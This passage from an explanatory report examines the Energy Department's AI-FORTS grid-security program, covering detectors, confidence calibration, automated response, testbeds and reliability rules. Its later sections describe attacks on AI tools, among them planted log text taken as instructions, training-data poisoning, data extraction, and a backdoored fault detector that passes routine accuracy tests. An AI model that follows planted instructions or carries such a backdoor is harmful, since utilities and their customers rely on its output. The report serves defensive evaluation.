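Sources differ on the next steps for C2E2 itself. In September, the Department said the next phase of research would be understanding and preventing hallucinations, as Sandia Lab News had already reported. ExecutiveGov's November article does not mention hallucinations and instead lists the readable impact assessments planned for the coming year.

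The team can do both, and GANDALF may take over much of the work on hallucinations. But the order matters, because a security analyst in the middle of an incident has little time to check an impact assessment, which might state how many customers could lose power or whether a hospital is among them. If the team cannot yet measure how often its language models make up a voltage, it has little basis for trusting their estimates of how many customers are at risk.

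## Tools that explain alarms and respond to attacks

After a detector raises an alarm, a utility's staff have to work out what it means, decide whether to believe it and choose a response. Two of Sandia National Laboratories' AI-FORTS projects, CALYPSO and CyPhyAI, deal with these steps. Sandia has published goals for both but no results. The available test results come from older projects, including the detector that preceded C2E2.

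### Sandia's autoencoder

Sandia's team trained its autoencoder only on readings from normal operation, so a large error in rebuilding new readings is a sign of trouble. Fragkos, Blakely and colleagues, in *Cyber-Physical Data Fusion & Threat Detection with LSTM-Based Autoencoders in the Grid*, define the reconstruction error as

RE(x) = ‖x − x̂‖

Here x is the list of readings at one moment and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The team first scaled every reading to between 0 and 1. The errors it reports are about the size we would expect if it added up the absolute differences between the two lists.

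Suppose there are only three readings: a voltage, a current and the time a network message takes to travel to a device and back. In normal operation they are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the autoencoder rebuilds them as 0.52, 0.39 and 0.12. The error is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02, or 0.05. Then an attacker floods the network with traffic, and the message time jumps to 0.90 while the other two readings stay the same. The autoencoder was not trained on readings like these, and it rebuilds them as 0.45, 0.42 and 0.20. The error is now 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.70, or 0.77. If the threshold is 0.10, the program raises an alarm.

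Nearly all of that error comes from the network reading, which suggests a cyber event. Shamina Hossain-McKenzie, who led the project, told Tech Briefs that the team compares the errors of individual readings to distinguish cyber, physical and combined events.

The published test used an emulated network with nine buses and 111 readings. A generator and a line failed, and a flood of traffic then blocked the control center's command to disconnect some customers so that the remaining generators could keep up. The grid's frequency became unstable. Reconstruction errors were between 5 and 9 in normal operation and between 30 and 50 afterward. With a threshold of 9, the autoencoder classified every test example correctly. A version that used only network data was right 96.19 percent of the time, and one that used only physical data was right 98 percent of the time.

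This attack was easy to detect, since any threshold from 9 to 30 would have worked equally well. A stealthy attack could be much harder to detect because the error is a sum over 111 readings. Falsifying one reading, even by its whole range, may add only about 1 to the total. An error of 6 would then become about 7 and stay below the threshold, unless the false reading also made the others be rebuilt less accurately. Fragkos and colleagues left stealthier attacks, such as false data, for later work.

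The perfect score may also overstate the benefit of combining the two kinds of data. When Blakely, Fragkos and colleagues compared three ways of condensing such data, the plots for physical data alone and for the combined data were nearly identical. They suspect that the physical readings dominated because there were more of them and because they had to stretch the slower network data to match. In the nine-bus test, physical readings arrived every 33 milliseconds and network readings once a second.

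Fragkos and colleagues suggested that the errors of individual readings might also help to locate an attack, which the autoencoder could not do.

### The solar farm test

Sandia uses the name griDNA for the system built around the autoencoder. According to Sandia Lab News' *Protecting the grid with artificial intelligence*, it runs on inexpensive single-board computers or as software on existing equipment, such as Sierra Nevada Corporation's Binary Armor security device. Each sensor monitors the equipment where it is installed. Sensors on the same owner's network share data and alerts, which helps operators see whether a problem is in one place or several. Different owners exchange only results and alerts, so a utility can warn its neighbors without revealing the layout of its network.

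With enough sensors, this gives a rough location. But a utility would have to buy and maintain a sensor for every area it wanted to distinguish, and a disturbance that spreads could set off several sensors at once.

The team tested the autoencoder in emulation, then on small computers connected to a simulated grid, and finally at the Public Service Company of New Mexico's Prosperity solar farm. The field test began in summer 2024, according to T&D World's *Sandia National Laboratories’ Research Team Develop AI Algorithms to Detect Physical Issues* (2025). Sandia's public accounts describe the installation but give no detection rate or count of false alarms. A solar farm would be a good place to count false alarms, because passing clouds can change its output within seconds.

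Sandia has also published two different readiness levels for griDNA, on a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in regular use). Sandia National Laboratories' *griDNA* (2025), a sheet for potential commercial partners, gives level 4, which normally means that the technology has worked in a laboratory. Sandia's project page gives level 8 and labels this a correction. *Sandia's griDNA gives the grid a sixth sense at the edge* (Buntz, 2025) describes level 8 as a completed system that has qualified in the field. But Sandia also uses the project page to ask infrastructure companies for pilots, field tests and sample data, which is odd for a technology at that stage. Level 8 is hard to check until Sandia publishes field measurements.

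Sandia's team learned from staff at the New Mexico utility that cyber defenders and system operators needed a fast, automatic connection. Hossain-McKenzie says in Tech Briefs' video that the utility's defenders and operators work in separate buildings. A defender who sees slow network traffic may not know that operators are trying to shed load, and an operator who sees a command fail may assume that a device is broken.

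### What CALYPSO is supposed to explain

CALYPSO is meant to detect threats, explain their root causes and show operators how confident it is. Sandia wants it to run on small computers near the equipment and to keep a human in the loop, so that operators can come to trust models whose reasoning they can't inspect. A detector near the equipment can keep working if the connection to the control center fails, but a small computer limits the size of the model.

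Operators need an explanation of unusual readings as well as a list of them. In the nine-bus test, an operator could have seen an unstable frequency, abnormal currents and slow network messages. A root-cause explanation would be that a generator and a line had failed, and that the command to shed load had not arrived because someone was flooding one substation's network with traffic. The operator would then know to send the command by another route.

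Finding the cause is difficult because network trouble and electrical trouble often occur together, and either can cause the other. An attacker can block a command, which lets the frequency fall. A storm can bring down a line, and dozens of devices then report the fault at once and slow the network. The order of events would help distinguish these cases, but network readings taken only once a second may not show which change came first.

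Engineers have the same trouble in data centers. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes measurements there as noisy, incomplete and out of sync with one another. A utility's measurements have these problems too, so CALYPSO will sometimes need to report that it can't determine the cause.

Fragkos leads a related project at Sandia National Laboratories. The lab's fact sheet, *MetaShield* (2026), describes a system that tries to identify cause and effect in grid data, rather than only correlation, and selects the detection model or combination of models best suited to current conditions. Sandia claims this reduces both false alarms and missed attacks, but the fact sheet gives no figures.

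Even a clear explanation can be wrong. As a column in HSToday puts it, explainability is not the same as evidence. A model may correctly identify the voltage reading that triggered an alarm when the real problem is a broken meter. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the agency wrote with partners from six other countries, recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors and their own senses. For a suspicious voltage, that could mean sending a technician with a handheld meter.

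### When a confidence score is useful

A confidence score helps an operator only if the numbers mean what they appear to mean. A detector is calibrated if, among all the alarms to which it gives a probability p, a share p turn out to be real:

P(real | score = p) = p

If a detector gives each of 200 alarms a score of 90 percent, about 180 of them should be real if the detector is calibrated. If only 60 are real, the detector is overconfident, and an operator who relies on its scores will take drastic action too often.

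Researchers check whether a detector's confidence scores are reliable by grouping predictions with similar scores and counting how many in each group were right. Hossain-McKenzie, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonized Automatic Relay Mitigation of Nefarious Intentional Events (HARMONIE)*, plotted these results for an earlier Sandia detector, using score ranges 0.1 wide and leaving out any range with fewer than ten examples. The detector classified its emulated validation data perfectly, so most of its scores were probably near 0 or 1. Such a plot gives little evidence about whether a score of 0.6 can be trusted, which matters because operators need the most help with uncertain cases.

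Calibration can also fail when a detector moves from the laboratory to a utility. Suppose half of the test examples are attacks, and nine in ten of the examples that the detector scores at 90 percent are attacks. If only one period in 10,000 at the utility contains an attack, the odds of an attack given the same readings are about 9 to 9,999, or a probability of 0.09 percent. The detector would still display 90 percent unless someone corrected it.

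To make that correction, the utility would have to know how common attacks are, which nobody does. It could more easily calibrate a score for how likely an alarm is to reflect a real problem, because broken meters and faulty inverters are common enough to count. Staff would record what they found after each alarm and adjust the scores every few months. A separate score could estimate how likely the cause is to be an attack, with a warning that it rests on much less evidence.

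Sandia would need to show both that CALYPSO's scores are calibrated and that they separate real problems from false alarms, because a calibrated score can still be useless. For example, a program that always reports a 0.01 percent chance of attack is perfectly calibrated if one period in 10,000 contains an attack, but it never helps anyone find one.

### How CyPhyAI could choose a response

CyPhyAI is meant to analyze network and physical data together, select and coordinate a response, and then recommend it or carry it out. Sandia says it will "radically increase" speed and accuracy, but this is a project goal. Whether the system will act alone, and in which cases, is an open question. Alex Haddad, who manages Sandia's grid security department, describes AI-FORTS as empowering human decision-makers, while CyPhyAI's stated goals include autonomous action.

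HARMONIE, which Sandia developed with Texas A&M University, shows how such a system might work. It builds on special protection schemes, which utilities already use to take a fixed action when a fixed condition occurs. For example, if a certain line fails while demand is high, the scheme disconnects a certain group of customers. Engineers test these conditions and actions in advance, but they can't anticipate every attack. HARMONIE therefore classifies events as normal, cyber, physical or cyber-physical, and uses the result to choose among cyber and physical responses.

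In one emulated test on a 39-bus network, an attacker falsified the data that reached the control center. HARMONIE isolated a substation's communications and rerouted the traffic. Its developers designed it to supplement fixed schemes, which they expected to remain crucial.

The choice of response can matter more than the alarm. Suppose two parallel lines, each able to carry 10 megawatts safely, supply 4,000 homes. On a winter evening the homes use 12 megawatts, and each line carries 6. An alarm indicates that an unfamiliar computer has changed the settings of the relay protecting line 1. The relay might now trip for no reason, or fail to trip when a tree falls on the line.

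The utility could respond by opening the breakers on line 1, so that the relay no longer matters. All 12 megawatts would then flow through line 2, 20 percent more than it can safely carry. If line 2's protection disconnects it, all 4,000 homes lose power because of the utility's own response, when the intruder had only changed a setting. At 3 a.m., when the homes use 7 megawatts, the same response would be safe.

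The other response is to cut the relay's network connection, leave the breakers closed and send a technician to restore the settings. The power stays on, but until then the relay has the wrong settings and operators can't control it remotely. If the connection also carries commands to shed load, cutting it has the same effect as the attack in the nine-bus test.

A program with only network data would detect the new settings but could not determine that line 2 has no room for another 6 megawatts. A program with only physical data would find nothing wrong, because both lines carry a normal load. These gaps are the best argument for combining the two kinds of data. The check that rejects the first response is simple arithmetic, so a utility could put it in ordinary software that CyPhyAI cannot override.

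The confidence score enters here too. A response is worth its cost if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the attack is real, L is the harm the response would prevent, and C is the cost of the response. Suppose a successful attack would cut off 4,000 homes for six hours, or 24,000 customer-hours. If disconnecting the relay from the network costs the equivalent of 100 customer-hours, it is worthwhile when p is above about 0.4 percent.

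The utility could also open line 1 safely in the evening if it first disconnected 2 megawatts of demand, or about 670 homes. Three hours of this would add up to roughly 2,000 customer-hours without power, so p would have to be above 8 percent to justify it. A true 90 percent would justify either response, but the miscalibrated 90 percent in the earlier example would justify neither, because the actual probability was 0.09 percent.

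### Automatic response or human approval

The argument for automatic response is speed. Fragkos told Sandia Lab News that "if you have 10 different AI agents attacking your system, you need something" that can examine all the data very fast. When a large generator fails, the grid's frequency can fall too quickly for people to discuss which customers to disconnect. Protective relays and special protection schemes already act without human approval, and the grid could not run safely if they had to wait for it.

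There is some evidence that automated responses to cyberattacks can work in time. According to the Department of Energy's summary, VMAR, an Idaho National Laboratory project on validating and measuring automated response, measured the delays of six response systems on four testbeds that utilities provided. It found automated response feasible in operational technology. This finding concerns whether the systems can run without slowing the equipment down, so it does not show that they would choose good responses to an unfamiliar attack.

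A project at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory comes closer to testing the physical outcome. *Integration and Validation of Multi-Layer Mitigation Strategies for Cyber Physical Systems Resilience* (Nandanoori, Westman and colleagues, 2025) reports that control strategies were effective under both natural events and cyber-physical attacks in tests on detailed models of grids with many inverters. As with HARMONIE, the tests did not use a working grid.

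CISA and its partners advise utilities to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop, and say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions there. False alarms can cause unnecessary downtime, and closely linked automatic actions raise the risk of cascading failures, in which each disconnection overloads the next piece of equipment.

The rarity of attacks makes the problem worse. A utility might go ten years without a serious attack on its control network, and every automatic response in that time would be to a false alarm or an ordinary fault. Staff would also learn little about how the system handles a real attack. An attacker who understood the system could also trigger it on purpose, as with the relay on line 1.

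People also overreact. In 2021, hackers used a compromised password to get into Colonial Pipeline's network, and the ransomware attack that followed led to the first shutdown in the pipeline's 57-year history, as Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues recount. The company stopped the pipeline as a precaution. Human approval also loses its value if operators accept whatever appears on the screen. CISA warns of this overreliance, which is most likely when the system has been right many times in a row.

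Neither side's evidence supports one rule for every response. A sensible division would depend mainly on what happens if the alarm is false:

| Response | Effect of a false alarm | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a change of settings | An engineer has to repeat the change | Software |
| Ignore one relay's readings | Operators have less data for a while | Software, if other readings disagree with the relay |
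| Cut a device's network connection | Operators lose remote control of it | An operator, or software for a few minutes at most |
| Open a breaker or disconnect customers | Possible outage | An operator, except for fixed schemes that engineers tested in advance |

This would let software make the quick decisions that are easy to reverse. It would leave one gap, an attack that does serious damage within seconds and fits no fixed scheme. An AI system might respond to such an attack better than a person, but this is also the hardest case to test, and no published result shows that CyPhyAI or any other AI-FORTS tool can handle it.

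CISA also wants every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back on traditional automation or manual control. According to SC Media, the guidance recommends monitoring the AI's behavior so staff notice when a model starts to go wrong.

### Operating through compromise in practice

Offices usually respond to a network break-in by disconnecting the affected computers, cleaning them and starting again. A utility often can't do this without cutting off customers. CESER's idea of operating through compromise assumes that a persistent attacker will sometimes get in. The Department of Energy's 2027 budget request includes plans to refine and pilot AI tools for keeping systems running when that happens.

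In the example of the two lines, the utility can keep both lines in service even though it may not know for days how the intruder got in. Operators stop relying on the relay on line 1 and use other meters to calculate that line's load, subtracting line 2's 6 megawatts from the total of 12. A technician stays at the substation to operate the breaker by hand. If demand rises toward 20 megawatts, operators can ask large customers to use less before either line reaches its limit.

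HARMONIE includes a more automatic version of this idea. Relays in different parts of the grid compare measurements and vote on whether to trip a breaker, and the system can give a compromised relay's vote a weight of zero. Standard voting methods of this type need at least four participants to tolerate one that sends false information. They also assume that most of the relays are uncompromised, so a utility that uses the same relay model everywhere could lose this protection at once if an intruder found a flaw in that model.

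Any tool that helps a utility keep operating while its systems are compromised could itself be compromised, since it runs on the same networks as the equipment it protects. The last resort would then be to send people to the substations, as the Ukrainian companies did in 2015. CISA warns that staff who depend heavily on AI may lose the manual skills this requires, so a utility that adopts CyPhyAI would have to keep practicing how to run its grid without it.

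## Testing AI systems and bringing them into utilities

A utility that installs an AI tool to protect its grid also has to protect the tool. Saman Zonouz, who leads a Georgia Tech laboratory on power system security, calls AI "both a shield and a target for the grid". His laboratory has tricked AI systems with false or manipulated data in several studies, according to Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026).

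### How attackers can target the AI

The most direct attack alters the inputs of a working model. An intruder might falsify a few voltage readings so that a detector misses a disturbance, or change weather data so that a forecasting model predicts too little demand. Because language models process text, an intruder can also plant misleading sentences in a device's log, which a model may treat as facts or even as instructions.

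An attacker can also corrupt the data a model learns from, so that the utility installs a model that is already flawed.

Some attackers want information instead. A model may retain parts of the utility records it was trained on, and someone who can ask it enough questions may be able to extract confidential details, such as which substation supplies a military base.

An attacker who can't break into a utility directly may be able to get in through one of its suppliers. AI tools usually depend on code from many outside developers, and few buyers check all of it. In April 2026, attackers infected a popular open-source code library, and OpenAI had a near miss, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Most utilities have far fewer people than OpenAI to notice such tampering.

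### A corrupted model that passes its test

In May 2026, Jean and Kuniyilh showed that a corrupted model can be hard to detect. They trained a model to detect and locate faults on a simulated version of the 123-bus feeder, the same test case Sandia used for C2E2. They also trained a corrupted version. On ordinary data, the clean model had an accuracy of 0.87 and the corrupted one 0.84. But when the data contained the attacker's hidden signal, the corrupted model tended to mistake faults for normal operation.

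A routine accuracy check would miss this because the test data don't contain the signal, and without it the corrupted model behaves almost normally. A larger test of the same kind would only measure the 0.84 more precisely.

The small drop in accuracy is also a weak warning. A utility usually has only the model it bought, with no clean copy for comparison. Even if the supplier had promised an accuracy of 0.87, the utility could easily put the drop down to chance, because an uncorrupted model with that true accuracy would score 0.84 or less on about one in eight tests of 200 cases.

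The experiment used only simulated data, and the attacker needed some influence over the training. The simulated faults were voltages that were too high or too low. Ordinary voltage alarms can detect these, so a utility that kept its old alarms running alongside the model would still have some protection. The utility could also ask the supplier where the training data came from and who could have changed them. Few utilities employ the specialists needed to search the model itself for hidden behavior, which is a good reason to have a shared testbed.

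### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed in April 2026. Users upload an AI model meant for energy operations, planning or grid management and run various attacks against it. The testbed estimates how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to reveal sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker has compromised it. Utilities, grid operators, technology suppliers, laboratories and other qualified organizations can use the testbed, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

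Running the same attacks on several models lets a utility compare them directly. Suppose a utility is choosing between two models that forecast demand, which averages 500 megawatts. Model A is off by 2 percent on normal data and by 15 percent when an attacker alters some of the weather readings. Model B is off by 3 percent on normal data and by 5 percent under the same attack. A utility that compared only accuracy on normal data would buy model A, and an attack could then throw its forecast off by 75 megawatts instead of 25. These numbers are invented, and the Department's launch announcement includes no scores for real models.

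A test of the model alone can still mislead the utility. Another program in the control room might discard weather readings that disagree with those from nearby stations, which would make model A's weakness matter much less. Model B's resistance to false readings would not protect the utility if an attacker could change its forecast on the way to the operators' screens.

Language models depend even more on their surroundings. The same model can behave differently if someone rewrites its instructions, rewords a question or gives it a new tool. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that ordinary benchmarks change only the model, so they can fail to predict how a system will perform in use.

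The Department announced a second Livermore testbed, Stormbreaker, in July to deal with this problem. It builds on Mjölnir and tests language models and AI agents in power systems and operational technology. Users can change one component at a time and measure the effect, a method the Department calls configuration transfer. For example, a utility could test an agent that investigates alarms with read-only access, then test it again with permission to change relay settings, keeping the model, instructions and alarms the same.

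Stormbreaker can also make a task harder until the model fails, which the Department calls limit discovery. The alarm agent might handle 10 or 50 alarms at once but start to confuse substations at 200. The utility would then know not to rely on it during a major storm. Users can run the same kinds of test to find out how much a model would help an attacker, so Stormbreaker could also supply some of the evaluations that the program promises under Secure From AI.

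Both testbeds have links to AI-FORTS, though the Mjölnir launch announcement does not mention the program. The Department of Energy's *CESER Strategic Plan 2026–2030* describes AI-FORTS as a program to "expand the AI testbed", and the Stormbreaker announcement refers interested organizations to AI-FORTS. The Department's Grid Deployment Office funds a separate effort called AMARANTH at Idaho National Laboratory. According to the laboratory, researchers and companies work together there on testing AI for the grid.

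### How STAISYS is supposed to work

Sandia National Laboratories' AI-FORTS project, Scaled Testing for AI Systems (STAISYS), is meant to test AI inside a whole energy system. Sandia has published the project's goals but no results.

The researchers start by building an emulated energy system. Sandia's emulation specialists use "emulation" to mean a model whose virtual hardware runs the real software and communication protocols. A virtual controller can therefore have the same security flaw as a physical one in a substation, and messages between virtual devices can arrive late, as they might on a real network.

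They then connect an AI component, such as a detector for attacks on a feeder. The detector receives its data over the emulated network and sends its alarms to an emulated control center. If the AI can also send commands, those commands change the emulated grid and therefore the next readings the AI receives.

Next, the researchers simulate an attack. To make it realistic, they have to decide who the attacker is and what that attacker can reach. For example, someone who has broken into one inverter can falsify that inverter's readings, while a dishonest supplier might be able to corrupt the whole detector. Sandia also plans to develop "AI kill chains", a term adapted from ordinary cybersecurity, where a kill chain lists the steps of an attack from the first preparations to the final effect. Such a list would help the researchers find where a defender could stop the attack.

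Finally, the researchers repeat the experiment many times and analyze the results statistically. Because the AI is part of a working system, they can count its wrong answers and also measure their consequences. If an attack makes the detector miss an alarm but a protective relay keeps the power on, the error matters less than the detector's accuracy score suggests.

### Why one run isn't enough

Suppose an intruder attacks the emulated grid in every run and also attacks the detector in half of them. The researchers want to know whether attacking the detector makes outages more likely. The true rates, which they don't know yet, are outages in 10 percent of runs when the detector works normally and 30 percent when it is under attack.

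If they do one run with the detector working normally and one with it under attack, there is a 66 percent chance that both runs end the same way, so the attack seems to make no difference. There is a 7 percent chance that an outage occurs only when the detector works normally, which would suggest that attacking it helps the utility. In the remaining 27 percent of cases, an outage occurs only when the detector is attacked, which would correctly suggest that the attack harms the utility.

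With 20 runs of each kind, the researchers would see on average 2 outages with the normal detector and 6 with the attacked one, but chance alone could plausibly produce a gap that large. With 100 runs of each, the averages would be 10 and 30, which would be convincing evidence of a real difference.

These 200 runs cover one attack on one detector. If each run lasts an hour, they take more than eight days on one machine. Testing five attacks on each of four detectors, with 100 runs per combination and 100 normal runs per detector, would take 2,400 runs, or 100 days.

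Sandia had this problem in an earlier project. Thorpe, Coffey and colleagues (2025), in *DRE*, describe an experiment on an emulated refueling station at a shipping port that was connected to the local power grid. They released a simulated computer worm and varied two settings that controlled how aggressive it was. They expected the station's resilience to change steadily with the settings, but the results were so scattered that they found little if any relationship.

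The worm spread with unpredictable timing and in an unpredictable order, although the team had assumed that the emulated system would behave the same way every time. The worm could also infect the same machine repeatedly until the machine ran short of memory. These effects were much stronger than those of the two settings. Each run lasted an hour because emulated software works in real time. At first the team could do only one run at a time, but it later found a way to run experiments on several machines at once.

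Thorpe and colleagues recommend starting any such study with identical runs, to learn how much the results vary when nobody changes anything. If the variation comes from a mistake in the model, researchers should fix the mistake, but if real attacks vary in the same way, removing the variation would make the test less realistic.

The report doesn't mention STAISYS, but Sandia's internal research campaign on resilient energy systems funded that work and some of the research that Sandia's AI-FORTS projects draw on. STAISYS researchers should therefore know about the problem from the start.

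Even when an emulation is repeated many times, it leaves out some of what can go wrong with physical equipment. In another Sandia project, on grid controls, researchers connected their controller to real hardware and checked whether it still worked well when messages arrived late or data links slowed. A researcher on the project told Sandia Lab News that simulations don't really capture such communication problems. The team then tested the system at a wind energy site and a microgrid in Texas. An AI tool that passes STAISYS would need similar tests before a utility could rely on it.

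### DerGuard

Georgia Tech's DerGuard project uses AI to find and fix weaknesses in rooftop solar panels, vehicle chargers, batteries and other small energy equipment. The researchers want to first identify the sets of devices that would let an attacker cause the most trouble and then look for security flaws in those devices, according to Georgia Tech's *Department of Energy Awards $4.2 Million to Guard Power Grid*.

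They look for sets of devices because one home inverter can rarely do much harm. Five large inverters near the end of the same line might push the voltage outside its limits, while five of the same size scattered across the feeder might not. A feeder with 45 solar systems has about 1.2 million possible groups of five, too many for engineers to inspect. A program can narrow the search by using the size and location of each device and how power flows between them.

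Researchers at the University of Illinois are also working on the project. One of them, quoted in the university's *Securing the Grid's Edge*, said that an attacker could shut down an inverter or falsify the power values it reports. Another warned that attacks on inverters could overload transformers and transmission lines. Other partners include two national laboratories and the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association. Siemens and the New Jersey utility PSE&G advise the team.

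CESER funds DerGuard, but the project does not appear to be an AI-FORTS award. CESER selected it in February 2024 as one of 16 projects in a $45 million funding round, before the first known references to AI-FORTS, and Georgia Tech's announcement doesn't mention the program. DerGuard would fit under Secure With AI, so CESER could have counted it as part of AI-FORTS later, as it seems to have done with C2E2.

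The award may also involve less federal money than the announcement suggests. The contract database HigherGov lists a three-year, $3 million agreement between CESER and Georgia Tech, probably for DerGuard, from September 2024. It separately lists another $1.2 million, probably from the partners, which would bring the total to $4.2 million. If this is the right agreement, the project runs until about September 2027.

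### Confidential data and old equipment

A detector has to learn what is normal on a particular utility's network, so its developers need that utility's measurements and maps, which an attacker would also want. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) audits how well utilities protect such information, and its staff recommend limiting access to people who need it, according to GRC Report's *Federal Review Finds Strengths & Weak Spots in Utility Cybersecurity Programs*.

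A utility might therefore refuse to send its records to a laboratory, or remove so many details that the records are no longer useful. C2E2 might work nearly as well without the names of substations, but it is designed to use the connections between them. The developers could instead install the software at the utility and train it there. The records would then stay in place, but it would be harder for the developers to find out why the detector was making mistakes.

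With CESER funding, Berkeley Lab is developing another possible solution, a platform on which utilities across the country could share cybersecurity information while protecting their privacy. The project is one of two at Berkeley Lab that each received $4.9 million in a $39 million funding round for nine national laboratory projects.

Old equipment also limits the data. An old relay may report only whether a breaker is open or closed, which is too little for a detector that compares voltages across a feeder. If a new sensor costs $2,000 to install, putting 100 on each of 300 feeders would cost $60 million.

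CESER's experts advise energy companies on replacing "outmoded systems and aging architectures", according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025). But a utility normally has to pay for the new equipment and schedule the work without interrupting service.

### Reliability rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the bulk electric system, and FERC approves them for the United States. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover cybersecurity and classify computer systems as high, medium or low impact, depending on how much damage their loss could do to the grid.

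The bulk electric system generally starts at 100,000 volts, so these standards would not usually cover C2E2's 4,160-volt test feeder. They can apply if a utility connects the tool to a control center that also runs transmission lines. The table lists the standards that matter most for detection tools and their suppliers.

| Standard | Date | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-003-9 | In force since 1 April 2026 | Control suppliers' remote access to low-impact systems |
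| CIP-003-11 | FERC approved it in March 2026 | Protect remote users' passwords and detect intrusions at low-impact systems |
| CIP-015-1 | Takes effect on 1 October 2028 | Monitor traffic inside the networks of high-impact systems and of externally connected medium-impact systems at control centers |
| CIP-015-2 | Phased in from 1 October 2029 to 1 October 2031 | Extend monitoring to supporting systems, such as those that control access, and to medium-impact systems at other sites |

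The network monitoring standards could create demand for AI-FORTS tools because they require utilities to monitor traffic inside their protected networks as well as at the entrance. FERC approved CIP-015-2 on 10 August 2026, but the deadlines remain those set by the earlier version, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*.

A utility can probably comply by using conventional monitoring products. The first deadline is less than two years away, so it has reason to choose a product that other utilities already use. An AI monitoring tool might also count as one of the supporting systems that CIP-015-2 covers, in which case the utility would have to monitor the tool too.

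Remote access is a more immediate issue for suppliers. Under CIP-003-9, the operator of a low-impact site, such as a large solar farm, has to know when a supplier's remote connection is active and be able to disable it. pv magazine USA's *Navigating the new NERC requirements for vendor remote access* (2026) explains that "vendor" has a broad meaning, but that the standard excludes one-way data flows. A detector that only receives copies of a plant's readings should therefore be easier to approve than one whose supplier logs in to retrain it. A tool like CyPhyAI, which is meant to send commands as well as receive data, would face even more questions.

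FERC published its order on CIP-003-11 in the Federal Register on 24 March 2026. The new standard strengthens protection at low-impact sites because attackers could do serious damage by hitting many of them at once. FERC also approved 11 updated standards that let utilities use virtualization, which means running several virtual computers on one physical machine. This gives utilities more freedom to adopt modern tools and reduces the hardware they need, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*.

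Virtualization on a utility's own machines is different from using an outside cloud company. According to Industrial Defender's *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned*, FERC's staff thought in October 2025 that utilities probably could not show that cloud services complied with the standards then in force. This is a serious obstacle for any tool that depends on a large commercial language model in the cloud.

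FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) states that the staff's views do not bind the Commission. A utility could in principle persuade an auditor that its cloud service complies, but few would want to make their first attempt with an experimental AI tool.

FERC's staff found in their 2026 audits that AI tools were increasingly common inside utilities' regulated networks. They found that utilities generally controlled the tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access to systems and confidential information. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* summarizes the staff report, published on 13 October.

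A utility's approval of an AI product may not cover later updates. For example, a utility may approve an assistant that searches equipment manuals, and a few months later the supplier may add the ability to read network diagrams or run commands. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* discusses which updates should lead a utility to review its approval. A sensible rule would be to review any update that gives the AI access to new data or lets it take new actions, and to repeat the security tests whenever the supplier replaces the underlying model.

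Utilities may also have to check where a tool's software comes from. An executive order of 26 August 2026 declares a national emergency over foreign-produced equipment for the bulk-power system. Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026* notes that the order covers software and firmware, so it might affect an AI tool that uses foreign code.

### Staff and cost at small utilities

A large utility can assign engineers to train a detector, security analysts to investigate its alarms and lawyers to check the rules. At a small cooperative or town utility, a few people may do all of this along with their other work.

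A detector's alarm at 3 a.m. is useful only if someone responds to it. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes about five full-time employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and each person works fewer than 2,000 of them. If each employee costs $120,000 a year, a utility with 10,000 customers would spend $600,000 a year, or $60 per customer. A free detector from a national laboratory would not reduce this cost unless it raised few false alarms and explained its alarms clearly.

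Ten small utilities could share the service and each pay about $6 per customer. But the provider would then need data from each utility, and perhaps remote access to its systems, so an attacker who broke into the provider might reach all ten.

FERC's staff have already found a similar concentration among power producers. In several cases, an affiliate or outside company controlled generation for multiple operators from one place. Each operator had rated its own system as low impact, but together the plants met the criteria for medium impact. An AI service provider that could control equipment at many small companies might raise the same concern, and stricter rules would reduce the savings.

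### Moving quickly without opening a new way in

Sage Briscoe, the head of AI-FORTS, warned that new software can give attackers another way in. A detector, for example, needs connections to the systems it monitors, and its computer may hold passwords and a map of the network. An intruder who takes control of that computer could learn a lot about the grid even if the AI model works perfectly.

A utility can limit the danger by sending data to the detector over a one-way link and giving it no passwords that work elsewhere. Someone who compromised the detector could still make it raise false alarms or miss real attacks, but could not use it to open a breaker. A response tool has to send commands, so it can't be protected this way. The utility would have to limit which commands the tool can send and keep a way to disconnect it.

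Zonouz also thinks utilities should prepare for AI systems to fail, because no one can build one that never breaks down or comes under attack. His goal is a grid that keeps operating safely when that happens.

Andrew McClure, whom the Department selected in late July 2026 to lead CESER, wants to shorten the time it takes to move promising technologies into the field. In September, he told a cybersecurity conference that "everything that we will do will be with an eye toward commercialization", according to MeriTalk. The office plans to work more closely with companies and invest where the private sector can speed up adoption.

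There is a good case for commercialization. A utility that relies on a detector for ten years needs someone to fix its flaws, answer calls at night and adapt it to new equipment. Research laboratories are rarely set up to do that for hundreds of customers. The danger is that a company will sell a tool because it did well in a simulation, before anyone has measured its false alarms on a working grid or tested whether attackers can corrupt it.

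Briscoe also called research on AI cybersecurity long-term work, according to ExecutiveGov. That fits McClure's goal if CESER releases tools in stages. A company could start with a detector that only advises operators, publish the detector's test results from Stormbreaker or STAISYS, and wait for a year of field data before letting the software change anything on the grid. CESER has not said whether it will require such tests before a company can sell a tool that AI-FORTS paid for.

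### What utilities use now

No utility is publicly known to use an AI-FORTS tool in its regular operations. The Department of Energy doesn't name any of the program's utility partners. CESER and Livermore have opened their testbeds to utilities, but the launch announcements don't name any utility that has used either one.

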